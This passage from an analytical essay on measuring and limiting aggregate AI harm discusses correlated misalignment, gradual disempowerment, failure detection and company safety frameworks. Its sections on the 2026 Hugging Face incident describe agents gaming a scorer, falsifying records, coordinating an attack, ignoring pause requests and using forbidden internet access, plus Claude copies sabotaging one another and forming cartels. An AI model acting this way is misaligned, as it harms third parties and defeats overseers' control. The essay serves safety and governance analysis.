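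In Christiano's story, m rises as the crisis grows, because each failure moves the remaining systems further from familiar conditions. An analyst who measured m in ordinary years would underestimate its value in a crisis. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and he acknowledged that any precise story of a catastrophe is very unlikely to come true.

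### Whether similar systems would turn on people together

In December 2020 two AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, debated online how alike advanced AI systems would be. Hubinger expected them to be very alike. Training a model costs far more than running it, so most organisations would use copies of an existing model, and competitors would imitate a method that had already worked. Developers would also use each generation of AI to help build the next. He therefore thought the advanced systems in use would probably be either all aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals people intended, or all misaligned.

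Hubinger argued that if the AI systems were misaligned and good at hiding it, they could easily coordinate because they would be so similar. They could wait for the best moment and then all turn against people at once, without an earlier, smaller betrayal to warn us.

Shah disagreed with each step:

- Systems might use the same algorithms but have different fine-tuning, the further training that prepares a model for particular tasks. Shah expected this to affect alignment. He still thought most systems would end up similarly aligned, but because people would work to make them so.
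- Similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation. People are very similar to one another and still fail to cooperate, and even identical systems could fight if each wanted something for itself.
- Partial failures should come first. A misaligned system might be too incompetent to avoid getting caught, or might take a risk because its owner was about to replace it. An AI could trick a chief executive into handing over a company's money long before any AI could take over the world.

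Hubinger replied that fine-tuning mostly directs a capable model to a task without changing its underlying goals. He also thought a system facing replacement would have little reason to take risks if its successor had similar goals. Another participant compared the situation to a planned mutiny, in which sailors can stay quiet until they have enough support to win. Shah accepted that there might be no failed takeover before a successful one, but he still expected smaller deceptions. Part of the dispute was about how serious an event must be to count as a warning.

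### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

The best test so far is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a difficult hacking test and intended to keep them separate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 took part in the attack. The investigators warn that they relied heavily on AI agents to read the records and that those agents made errors.

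Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. The incident thus began with a shared cause and became coordinated once agents started to share discoveries and divide up the work.

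The evidence favours Hubinger's view that similar systems go wrong together, when those systems are copies in similar situations. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal model, and during the main attack more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board soon joined in. But those agents were not a random sample. Anderson suggests in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Some agents that found it refused to take part, calling the attack unethical.

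Shah's claim that later choices affect alignment also has support. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure on this test more than a hundredfold. Anderson describes a case involving training instead. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and run businesses, Claude began lying and forming illegal cartels in a simulated competition between vending businesses. Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

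Shah was largely right that similarity does not ensure cooperation. Anthropic gave three copies of one model the same software project but told each to convert it to a different programming language. The copies sabotaged one another, for example by locking accounts and writing programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But with Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had locked the others out.

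Copies with compatible goals have cooperated much more readily. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own tasks, because the results might help others cheat. Agents running a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, so cooperation did not require identical systems. Anderson reports that the UK AI Security Institute also found agents running Mythos 5, which is not an OpenAI model, using public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. Sharing a goal seems to matter more than sharing a base model, although agents with the same model and the same impossible task are more likely to share a goal.

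Partial failures came first, as Shah predicted. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", but there were earlier warnings within it. An agent left a note for others on 12 May, and OpenAI staff noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access later that month. The people handling a related security problem in early July did not understand what these signs meant, and hacking tests resumed. The main attack began about six weeks after staff first noticed the signs.

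The incident is weaker evidence against Hubinger's prediction about deception. He defined a warning shot as obvious, real-world harm from a deployed model, and OpenAI had never released the model that drove the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that agents tried to falsify their records to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The agents also planned openly in their written reasoning. The incident therefore cannot show whether other agents are hiding long-term goals and waiting.

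Anderson instead concludes that hundreds of agents can turn to harmful behaviour within days without having planned it, if the idea spreads between them or they all meet the same trigger. He considers this less dangerous than a coordinated secret plan, but thinks AI companies underestimate it. A company with good evidence against hidden goals would still need to estimate the chance of such a sudden change.

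### When to count a group as one actor

Systems that fail together may form one incident without forming one actor. The million batteries cause a single blackout, but no group is trying to cause it. It makes sense to count AI systems as one actor when all of these are true:

- They are pursuing a joint result.
- They adjust their actions to one another to achieve it.
- The effort can continue if one member stops, because others take over its work.

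The attack on Hugging Face meets this standard. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that when the agent that created the message board was running low on its computing budget, it passed its work to a successor with more resources. The successor then assigned jobs to other agents. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work from that successor, directly or through other agents.

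However, the agents sometimes ignored requests to pause and interfered with one another's work. The actor responsible for the attack consists of only the roughly 700 agents that took part in it, not the 1,200 on the message board or the tens of thousands in the test.

| Case | Number of actors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A million batteries following one forecast | A million | They have no joint aim |
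| Three copies of Claude sabotaging one another | Three | Their goals conflict |
| Pricing agents that agree on minimum prices | One, for pricing decisions | They jointly keep prices up |
| Agents attacking Hugging Face | One, with about 700 members | They divided up the attack and replaced members |
| Claude agents carrying out parts of the cyberattack disclosed in 2025 | One, the hacking group | People directed the agents |

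The record should still include the number of members. Defenders need it because shutting down one agent out of 700 may achieve little. But someone estimating how often such attacks happen should count one attack, because the 700 decisions to join were not independent. Someone assessing what a similar group could do should test agents together, although coordination doesn't always add much. When Anthropic had 45 agents search for software flaws as a group, they found 266, compared with 21 for agents working separately. But the group used about four times as much computing and searched more of the code. In the parts that both searched, the two methods performed about equally well for the computing they used.

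In the running example, 20 purchasing agents secretly raised their spending limits and resisted correction, at a cost of $100 million. If they acted separately, there are 20 actors, each with access to one company's money. If they worked together, the loss is still $100 million, but one actor has access to the money of 20 companies, and it might keep that access even if 19 of them switched off their agents.

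## Adding up harm that is spread over time

In the running example, purchasing agents cost companies about $10 billion every year. A yearly report would show no change, even though unrepaired damage could be accumulating. An analyst therefore needs to know both the harm done this year and the stock of unrepaired harm left from this year and all earlier ones.

### Yearly harm and the stock

One rule connects the two figures:

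new stock = (1 − d) × old stock + this year's harm

Here d is the share of the old stock that people repair each year, for example when a company replaces the wrong parts and wins back its customers. If nobody repairs anything, d is 0 and the stock is the sum of every year's harm.

If $10 billion of new harm is added each year and people repair 5% of the stock, the stock levels off at $200 billion, where yearly repairs also come to $10 billion. The stock reaches $80 billion after ten years and $185 billion after fifty.

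Growth in yearly harm changes the result much more than repair does. In every row of this table, the first year's harm is $10 billion.

| Yearly harm | When the stock passes $1 trillion with no repair | With 5% repaired each year |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | After 100 years | Never |
| Grows by 10% a year | Year 26 | Year 29 |
| Doubles every year | Year 7 | Year 7 |

When harm doubles every year, most of the stock is always new, so even repairing half of the old stock each year delays reaching $1 trillion by only one year. But 200,000 agents could not sustain this growth for long. Harm in year seven would be $640 billion, from 128,000 failures, and the next doubling would require more failures than there are agents. For harm to keep doubling, companies would have to keep adding agents, or each failure would have to cost more.

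The period an analyst chooses can change the conclusion. If the agents cause a constant $10 billion of damage a year, the total is 1% of $1 trillion after one year and 10% after a decade. From 2027 through 2070, Carlsmith's deadline, the total is $440 billion, less than half of the $1 trillion in premise 4, even if none of the damage is repaired.

Yearly harm and the stock of unrepaired harm can move in opposite directions. Suppose the stock is $100 billion, people repair 5% of it during the year, and yearly harm falls from $10 billion to $8 billion. The stock still rises to $103 billion.

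Nobody can repair some harms, such as deaths, so these need their own stock with d = 0. If $1 billion of the yearly $10 billion in harm is permanent and people repair 5% of the accumulated remainder each year, the permanent part makes up more than a third of the total stock after a century.

The $200 billion ceiling also assumes that repairs grow along with the damage. If courts, insurers and engineers could never repair more than $8 billion a year, the stock would keep rising by $2 billion a year after it reached $160 billion. Repair capacity could even shrink. *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (2026) models an AI traffic controller that a city increasingly relies on. Emergency vehicles get priority less reliably, staff delay stepping in, and engineers retune the controller on traffic patterns it helped create. The resulting congestion is hard to reverse without outside help. The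 model is theoretical, so it is a reason to check whether d is falling, but it doesn't estimate how fast.

### Damage that weakens resilience

Besides adding to new harm, old harm could make society less able to survive the next shock. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems society depends on, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. She contrasts it with the more familiar "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent AI causes the catastrophe in one abrupt event.

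Her illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, distrust leads to riots, and governments preoccupied with their own crises fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

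Suppose, for example, that a society collapses if the cost of a shock plus the society's existing unrepaired harm exceeds $1 trillion. Suppose also that shocks above $800 billion occur about once in 100 years, and shocks above $500 billion about once in 20. The chance of collapse is then about 1% a year with $200 billion of unrepaired harm and about 5% with $500 billion. AI systems that caused the extra $300 billion would have made collapse about five times as likely, even if they had nothing to do with the shock.

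Kasirzadeh's scenario is less helpful for judging how much the earlier damage matters, because its trigger, a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, could be catastrophic even for a society without that damage. A stronger illustration would use a shock that today's institutions have already survived.

### Losing influence without a crisis

A slow catastrophe might not need a single triggering event. In the first part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes a world that goes "out with a whimper" because AI is better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. For example, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and persuading someone is easier than helping them work out what is true. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure, and AI lets organisations try far more strategies.

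In Christiano's scenario, people would correct the worst results for a while by choosing better measures and restricting manipulation. Eventually the system would become too complicated for human reasoning, and the corrections themselves would depend on trial and error aimed at some measurable target. Police forces, for example, might create a false sense of security and suppress complaints. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for some time.

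The same problem could distort a count of harm. Suppose the developer of the purchasing agents rewards them for few reported failures. The agents might learn to hide their mistakes, so that reports fall from 50 a year to 25 while actual failures rise from 2,000 to 3,000.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a different reason why people might lose control. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without people. Wages have made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, which gives people money to spend on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, so they have a reason to educate people and listen to them. Even the spread of harmful ideologies has been limited, because a community that destroys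 itself can no longer pass on its beliefs.

AI could remove this dependence in steps:

1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at more and more work, and companies that refuse to use it lose business.
2. People and companies stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which speeds up the change.
3. Wages provide a smaller share of income and taxes, so companies and governments have less reason to serve ordinary people.
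4. Companies that gain from the change use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in its favour.
5. People lose the means to reverse it.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder version relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

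A count of damage in dollars could miss relative disempowerment entirely, since the economy might be booming. A count for premise 4 could miss both versions, because the argument does not require any AI system to seek power. An analyst would have to track a measure closer to influence, such as the share of income that comes from wages or the share of important decisions that people make. A share that fell by 2% a year would halve in about 34 years, though no single year's drop would look alarming.

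### Whether societies would adapt

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. Voters, courts and unions may slow technology or change its direction. They could reduce the harm added to the stock each year or increase the share repaired. Some efforts to adapt have begun. Chalfant reports in *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants* that the non-profit RAISE US has raised more than $500 million to help American workers retrain and change jobs.

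Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, so the criticism is only partly fair. They expect people and organisations that resist to lose out to those that don't, and companies to use their growing wealth against restrictions. But this argument depends on incentives, which will vary in strength between industries and countries. RAISE US is an ambiguous example because its backers include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. AI companies are helping to pay for adaptation, which also gives them some influence over its form.

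Kasirzadeh considers a historical version of the objection, which is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that damage can spread worldwide, but most economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be irreversible.

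A further objection is that the feedback in these accounts is asserted and not measured. Adding one term to the rule makes the disagreement clearer:

new stock = (1 − d + g) × old stock + this year's harm

The new term, g, is the further harm that each dollar of existing damage causes in a year. Suppose new harm is $10 billion a year and d is 5%. If g is 3%, the stock levels off at $500 billion. If g is 7%, the stock keeps growing and passes $1 trillion in year 56. The stock levels off only if g is less than d, and nobody has measured either for AI's effect on society.

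*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes the central loop of *Gradual Disempowerment* more precise. It models a person's reliance on an AI adviser as a quantity that changes over time, and studies how the person's power erodes when the adviser is optimising for something else. Such a model can show conditions under which reliance would reinforce itself, but not how strong the effect is in a real economy. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to test models of feedback against historical data and controlled experiments.

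She also answers the complaint that accumulating risks are too complex to track. She thinks taking the complexity seriously would let people design monitoring for the right thresholds and early warning signs. This is a good reason to want such monitoring, but it does not show that anyone can build it.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that noticing a loss of control would not be enough for people to stop it. Institutions that treat human judgement as a slow and expensive step have a reason to remove it, so people could keep their votes and official positions while the real decisions were made elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that pressure in one area, such as the economy, would weaken people's ability to respond through another, such as politics.

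People are noticing parts of the change, but worry about a trend can become widespread long before people agree on its size or cause. Semafor's *Debatable* cites a February 2026 Gallup poll in which nearly one in five US employees thought it at least somewhat likely that AI or other new technology would eliminate their job within five years. The same article describes studies with conflicting findings on whether AI is reducing employment at all.

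### Why slow harm is easy to miss

A baseline that is updated every year can hide a gradual increase in harm. If failures among the purchasing agents rose by 3% a year, an analyst who compared each year with the one before would never see a large increase, but after 20 years there would be about 3,600 failures a year instead of 2,000. By then, few companies might still employ human buyers, so analysts could also lose that comparison.

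Harm can appear long after its cause. A company that stops training human buyers because an AI agent does its purchasing saves money immediately, but may find ten years later, when the agent fails, that nobody can take over. Delays matter most when the number of AI systems is growing rapidly. If harm takes five years to appear and the number of systems doubles every year, the harm visible today comes from one thirty-second as many systems as are now in use.

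Unlike a $5 million payment to the wrong supplier, a slow change in employment, trust or education has many possible causes besides AI systems, and several may have contributed.

### The missing white-collar jobs

All three difficulties affect a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), its main finding is that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say companies are holding back on hiring rather than laying people off, so a count of layoffs would miss most of the change.

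The report lists AI as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. Its subtitle, as given on the Burning Glass Institute's *All Research* page, is less cautious and begins "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers".

Researchers would need a convincing estimate of what would have happened without AI before they could attribute part of the gap to it. The predicted path is sensitive to small changes in the assumed growth rate. If other factors had slowed white-collar employment growth by about two thirds of a percentage point each year after 2019, they would account for the whole gap. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) mentions two possible factors, retirements and lower immigration, which both leave fewer people looking for work.

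Poleg (2026), in *Are You Unhired or Unfired?*, uses a different baseline. He predicts how many people nine large software companies would employ if their earlier relationship between revenue and staff had continued, and finds that they employ about 185,000 fewer. This baseline accounts for slow business growth, which a simple trend does not. But any change besides AI that lets a company earn more per employee, such as higher prices, would also produce "missing" jobs by this measure.

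Some baselines include the period being assessed. Irwin and Brown report that, in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. If AI began to reduce entry-level hiring in 2023, it also lowered that average, so the comparison understates the fall.

Researchers also need a comparison group, and the rest of the economy is a poor one. Health care companies added more than 387,000 jobs in 2025 while other employers cut more than 270,000, according to Hindustan Times, and an ageing population explains much of that growth. Boesler's *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI* gives a narrower comparison. Employment in 18 occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics considers exposed to AI fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while overall employment rose by 0.8%. Leaving out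 just one of the 18, medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the health sector, changes the fall to 1.6%.

A method called difference-in-differences can remove the effects of causes that affect both groups equally. Suppose jobs in exposed and unexposed occupations both grew by 1.5% a year before chatbots arrived, and that afterwards exposed jobs shrank by 0.5% a year while unexposed jobs grew by 0.5%. Annual growth fell by two percentage points in the exposed group and one point in the unexposed group, so the estimated effect of AI is a one-point reduction. This estimate is right only if growth would have changed by the same amount in both groups without AI. If high interest rates hurt software companies more than hospitals, interest rates caused some of the one-point reduction.

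In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) applied this method to 321 occupations, using records of how people use Claude. They found that real wage growth in the most exposed occupations declined 6.7% after 2023, but they detected no effect on employment. They estimate the lost income at $28 billion a year, which a count of missing jobs would leave out.

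Other evidence is mixed. Semafor cites a Stanford analysis that found early-career jobs in exposed fields fell by 4.8% in a year, and a study by the company Ramp that found firms grew their workforce by 10.2% in the two years after they adopted AI. Growing firms may be more likely to buy AI, so the Ramp result does not show that AI created the jobs. North Dallas Gazette's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026) describes an analysis of 155 million job postings that found no correlation between AI adoption and falling demand for workers. Postings are an imperfect measure of employment, because a company can advertise a job and never fill it. Official statistics can also miss work created by new technologies, according to Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs*.

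The most persuasive evidence would combine several of these approaches. Researchers would need to know when each company adopted AI and for which tasks. They could then check whether hiring fell soon afterwards, fell most for those tasks, and fell less at similar companies that adopted AI later. For now, 1.5 million is a reasonable estimate of the gap, but the share due to AI is unknown.

Even if we knew AI's share of the gap, we would still need to estimate how much the affected people lost. The US unemployment rate was 4% in November 2026, so many of the people who would have held these jobs are probably doing other work. Suppose AI caused a third of the gap, and the 500,000 people affected each earn $20,000 a year less than they would have. The harm would be $10 billion a year, the same as in the running example. If the gap stayed the same for a second year, the total lost income would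 reach $20 billion, but the number of jobs missing because of AI would still be 500,000.

### Detecting a slow rise

Statisticians can detect small, lasting increases with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection. The running example has about 167 failures a month. If they are independent, the monthly count has a standard deviation of about 13. The method works like this:

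1. Fix a baseline, here 167 failures a month.
2. Choose the smallest lasting rise worth finding, and set an allowance of half that size. For a rise of 13 failures a month, the allowance is 6.5.
3. Each month, add the number of failures to a running total, then subtract the baseline and the allowance. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Investigate when the total passes a threshold, such as 52, which is four standard deviations.

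If failures rise to 180 a month, the running total grows by 6.5 a month on average and passes the threshold after about eight months. Waiting instead for a single month with more than 206 failures, three standard deviations above the baseline, would take almost four years on average.

CUSUM can also detect a gradual rise. If the number of failures goes up by one each month, then ignoring random variation, the alarm goes off in month 17, when there are 184 failures.

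But it works only if the baseline stays fixed. If the analyst used the average of the previous 12 months instead, the count would never be more than 6.5 above the baseline. The allowance would cancel that difference, and the running total would stay at zero however high the count climbed.

More sensitive detection produces more false alarms. The next table gives approximate figures, assuming that an agency monitors 1,000 fleets like this one and that each false alarm costs $1 million to investigate.

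| | Threshold of 52 | Threshold of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay in finding a rise of 13 failures a month | 8.4 months | 10.4 months |
| Average time between false alarms for one fleet | 28 years | 78 years |
| False alarms a year across 1,000 fleets | 36 | 13 |
| Yearly cost of false alarms | $36 million | $13 million |

The lower threshold costs $23 million more a year, but it finds a real rise two months earlier, which could prevent 26 failures and save $130 million if investigators can stop the rise at once. It is therefore worth the cost if a rise of this size happens somewhere in the 1,000 fleets at least about once every five years. A threshold set much lower could cause so many false alarms that investigators stopped taking them seriously.

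The alarm does not show why the count rose. Companies might have started reporting more of their failures, or they might have bought more agents. If they bought more agents, the analyst should monitor the rate per agent instead of the count.

Shared causes make slow rises much harder to find. With the correlation of 0.05 used earlier, one bad year could set off the alarm without any lasting increase. If the analyst raised the threshold enough to ignore such years, a steady rise of 10% could go unnoticed for centuries.

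## Choosing between a limit per system and a limit on the total

Detecting a rise in failures does little good unless someone then has to act, and a limit can create that duty. A per-system limit applies to the harm or risk of one model, product or deployment, while a total limit applies to the sum across all the systems counted. AI companies and the EU rely almost entirely on per-system limits, most of which depend on what a model can do, whether or not it has caused harm.

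### The limits that companies and the EU use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It works like this:

1. Testers check whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level in any of the three areas.
2. If it has, staff list the ways in which the proposed deployment could lead to severe harm, and the safeguards against each.
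3. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and the company's leaders make the decision.
4. A model at the High level needs these safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level needs them during development too.

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Unlike California's SB 53, this definition doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so many smaller events could in principle add up to it. But OpenAI tracks a capability only if people would feel its harm immediately or could not remedy it. The purchasing agents in the running example would take 20 years to do $200 billion of damage at their usual rate, and companies would feel it a little at a time. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion in this version, partly because it thinks many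 of the solutions have to come from society as a whole.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, has a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The company was still applying that framework on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

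Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no dollar threshold. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Of the three companies, Anthropic comes closest to considering a total. It argues that what matters to society is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", and every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report covering all its public models. Anthropic (2026) says these reports quantify risk across those models, but the main claims in its August *Risk Report* (2026) use words such as "low" and "very unlikely", which nobody can add to another company's risk.

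Anthropic loosened its own limit because it was concerned about total risk across developers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 it separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. This may be true, but nobody has yet set an industry-wide limit to replace the old commitment.

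Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on critical capability levels, each the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. If a model reaches none of these levels, Google DeepMind considers its risk acceptable, and the rule doesn't mention the number of customers. If a model reaches a level for misuse, the company takes the scope of the deployment into account.

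All three companies can also consider their rivals' models. Google DeepMind reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models are already available with few safeguards. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic requires its board and an oversight trust to approve decisions that rely heavily on this kind of argument.

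The argument is reasonable for one company but can fail for a group. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%, and if one developer stopped, that chance would fall by less than two percentage points. Each developer could therefore continue on the grounds that stopping alone would change little. If any one of their models would be enough for the same attack, removing a single model would not reduce the risk of that attack, as with the two agents that leaked the same price list.

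The EU's AI Act has a separate test for general-purpose models with systemic risk. As Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, explain, the Act presumes that a model has the necessary "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate models on other grounds, including their number of users. Annex XIII of the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. If one base model served all 200,000 companies in the running example, it would meet that test with only 5% of them in the EU. (The figure of 45 million monthly users comes from a different law, the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms and search engines.)

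Counting users brings the law closer to a limit on the total, but only for one model at a time. Ten models with 9,000 business customers each would all stay below the threshold, even if they had the same flaw and together served 90,000 companies. Hacker and colleagues criticise the Act for tying systemic risk to the most advanced models, since smaller systems embedded in critical infrastructure could also cause widespread disruption. They propose assessing risk at four levels: one widely used model, several models that fail together, models built into large platforms, and models built into institutions such as courts or banks.

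| Framework | Threshold | What it assesses | Treatment of other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Capabilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | A deployment | Considers the background risk from rivals' models |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses | A model | Harm must come from one incident |
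| Anthropic | Capabilities, with no dollar figure | All its public models | Analyses industry-wide risk if it relies on its own share being small |
| Google DeepMind | Capabilities | A model | May consider what other public models can do |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation on grounds such as reach | A model | Users of different models do not add together |

None of these rules caps the summed harm of several developers' systems.

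### Three limits on the same agents

Suppose a regulator is considering three limits for the 200,000 purchasing agents: $1 billion per deployment, $1 billion per incident, and $1 trillion for all losses in a year. Failures with a shared cause count as one incident. The table gives the chance that each limit triggers in a given year, using the probabilities calculated earlier for shared causes.

| Arrangement | $1 billion per deployment | $1 billion per incident | $1 trillion per year |
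|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 0 | 0 | Practically zero |
| Four base models | 0 | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| One base model | 0 | 1% | 1% |

The limit per deployment never triggers because one agent's failure costs $5 million, which is only 0.5% of each company's limit. This is true even in a year when all the agents fail and the total reaches $1 trillion. The limit per incident triggers only if at least 200 failures have the same cause and investigators find it. The yearly limit triggers only if every agent fails.

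If the agents are independent, they cost companies about $10 billion every year without triggering any of the three limits. A lower yearly limit of, for example, $9 billion would catch this, because it would trigger almost every year. But if the agents share a single base model, the same limit would trigger in only 1% of years, after a trillion-dollar loss. A low limit on the total therefore detects steady harm well but gives no warning of a rare disaster.

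The limit per incident would also mislead a regulator who judged safety by how often it triggered. It triggers almost four times as often with four base models as with one, although four models make a trillion-dollar loss a million times less likely.

### Limits that apply before release

The main advantage of a per-system limit is that a company can apply it before anything goes wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to customers, and reports that the company has held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra. Constantin reports that in August OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. A limit based on past losses would not have required this, because the models had no customers to harm.

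But how well this kind of limit works depends on how accurately the developer assesses the model. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained this by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do.

A per-system limit also gives someone a duty to comply, though the right person is not always obvious. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that a developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while customers know their own uses but may never hear of the weaknesses. Some risks appear only when several companies' technology works together. They suggest dividing responsibility according to what each party contributes, knows and can control, with the user remaining primarily responsible. (Microsoft, which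 sells AI services, funded the research.)

A limit per system also has to change as the number of systems changes. If a regulator wants the purchasing agents' total expected loss to stay below $1 billion a year, each of the 200,000 agents can have an expected loss of $5,000, which means a failure rate of 0.1%. If another 200,000 companies buy agents, the limit for each agent has to fall to $2,500. The original owners would then have to halve their agents' failure rate, even though they had changed nothing.

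### Limits that apply to the sum

A total limit catches harm that is spread across many owners, but it can trigger too late. Suppose a flaw makes another 20,000 purchasing agents fail each week. A $1 trillion limit triggers at the end of week ten, when every agent has already failed. A $50 billion limit triggers halfway through the first week, in time to prevent up to $950 billion of losses. But if companies take three months to discover their failures, even the lower limit triggers after every agent has failed.

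It is also unclear who should act when a total limit is reached. Each owner can say that its own agent lost at most $5 million. Shutting down all the agents would penalise many companies whose agents were working well, and companies that saw the limit approaching might rush to deploy more agents before it took effect.

A regulator could avoid some of the delay by limiting the total risk instead of the losses so far. For example, it could require the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar loss to stay below 1 in 10,000. This limit is closer to targeting what people want to prevent, but the regulator would have to estimate how often shared causes occur, and there is little evidence about that. It would also still need a rule for dividing the permitted risk among developers and owners.

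### Whether a trillion dollars is a good warning sign

By Carlsmith's numbers, a trillion dollars of damage would be a serious warning, but far from proof of an approaching catastrophe. His estimates imply a chance of about 5.4% that his first five premises all hold. If the first four turn out to be true, that chance rises to 40%. Even then, he thinks humanity is more likely than not to keep or recover control.

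That 40% applies only to damage from misaligned power-seeking. Losses from purchasing agents could reach $1 trillion over a century with only $10 billion of that caused by power-seeking, and this would be poor evidence that AI was about to take over. A large total can also come from something unrelated to AI. Cutler and Summers estimated the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion, and the pandemic did not permanently disempower any government.

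People could also lose power while little damage is being measured, either through gradual disempowerment or because misaligned systems behaved well until nobody could stop them. In the second case, most of the damage would come after the last chance to respond.

| | Less than $1 trillion of damage | More than $1 trillion of damage |
|---|---|---|
| People keep control | A few decades of ordinary purchasing errors | More than a century of those errors |
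| People lose control | Gradual disempowerment in a growing economy, or a sudden takeover by systems that had behaved well | The power-seeking in Carlsmith's fifth premise |

A fixed dollar threshold also becomes a smaller share of the world's output as the economy grows. A trillion dollars was about 1% of yearly output in 2021. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same loss would be about 0.1%, and society could probably absorb it more easily. A threshold set as a share of output would solve this problem, but it would still measure damage rather than power.

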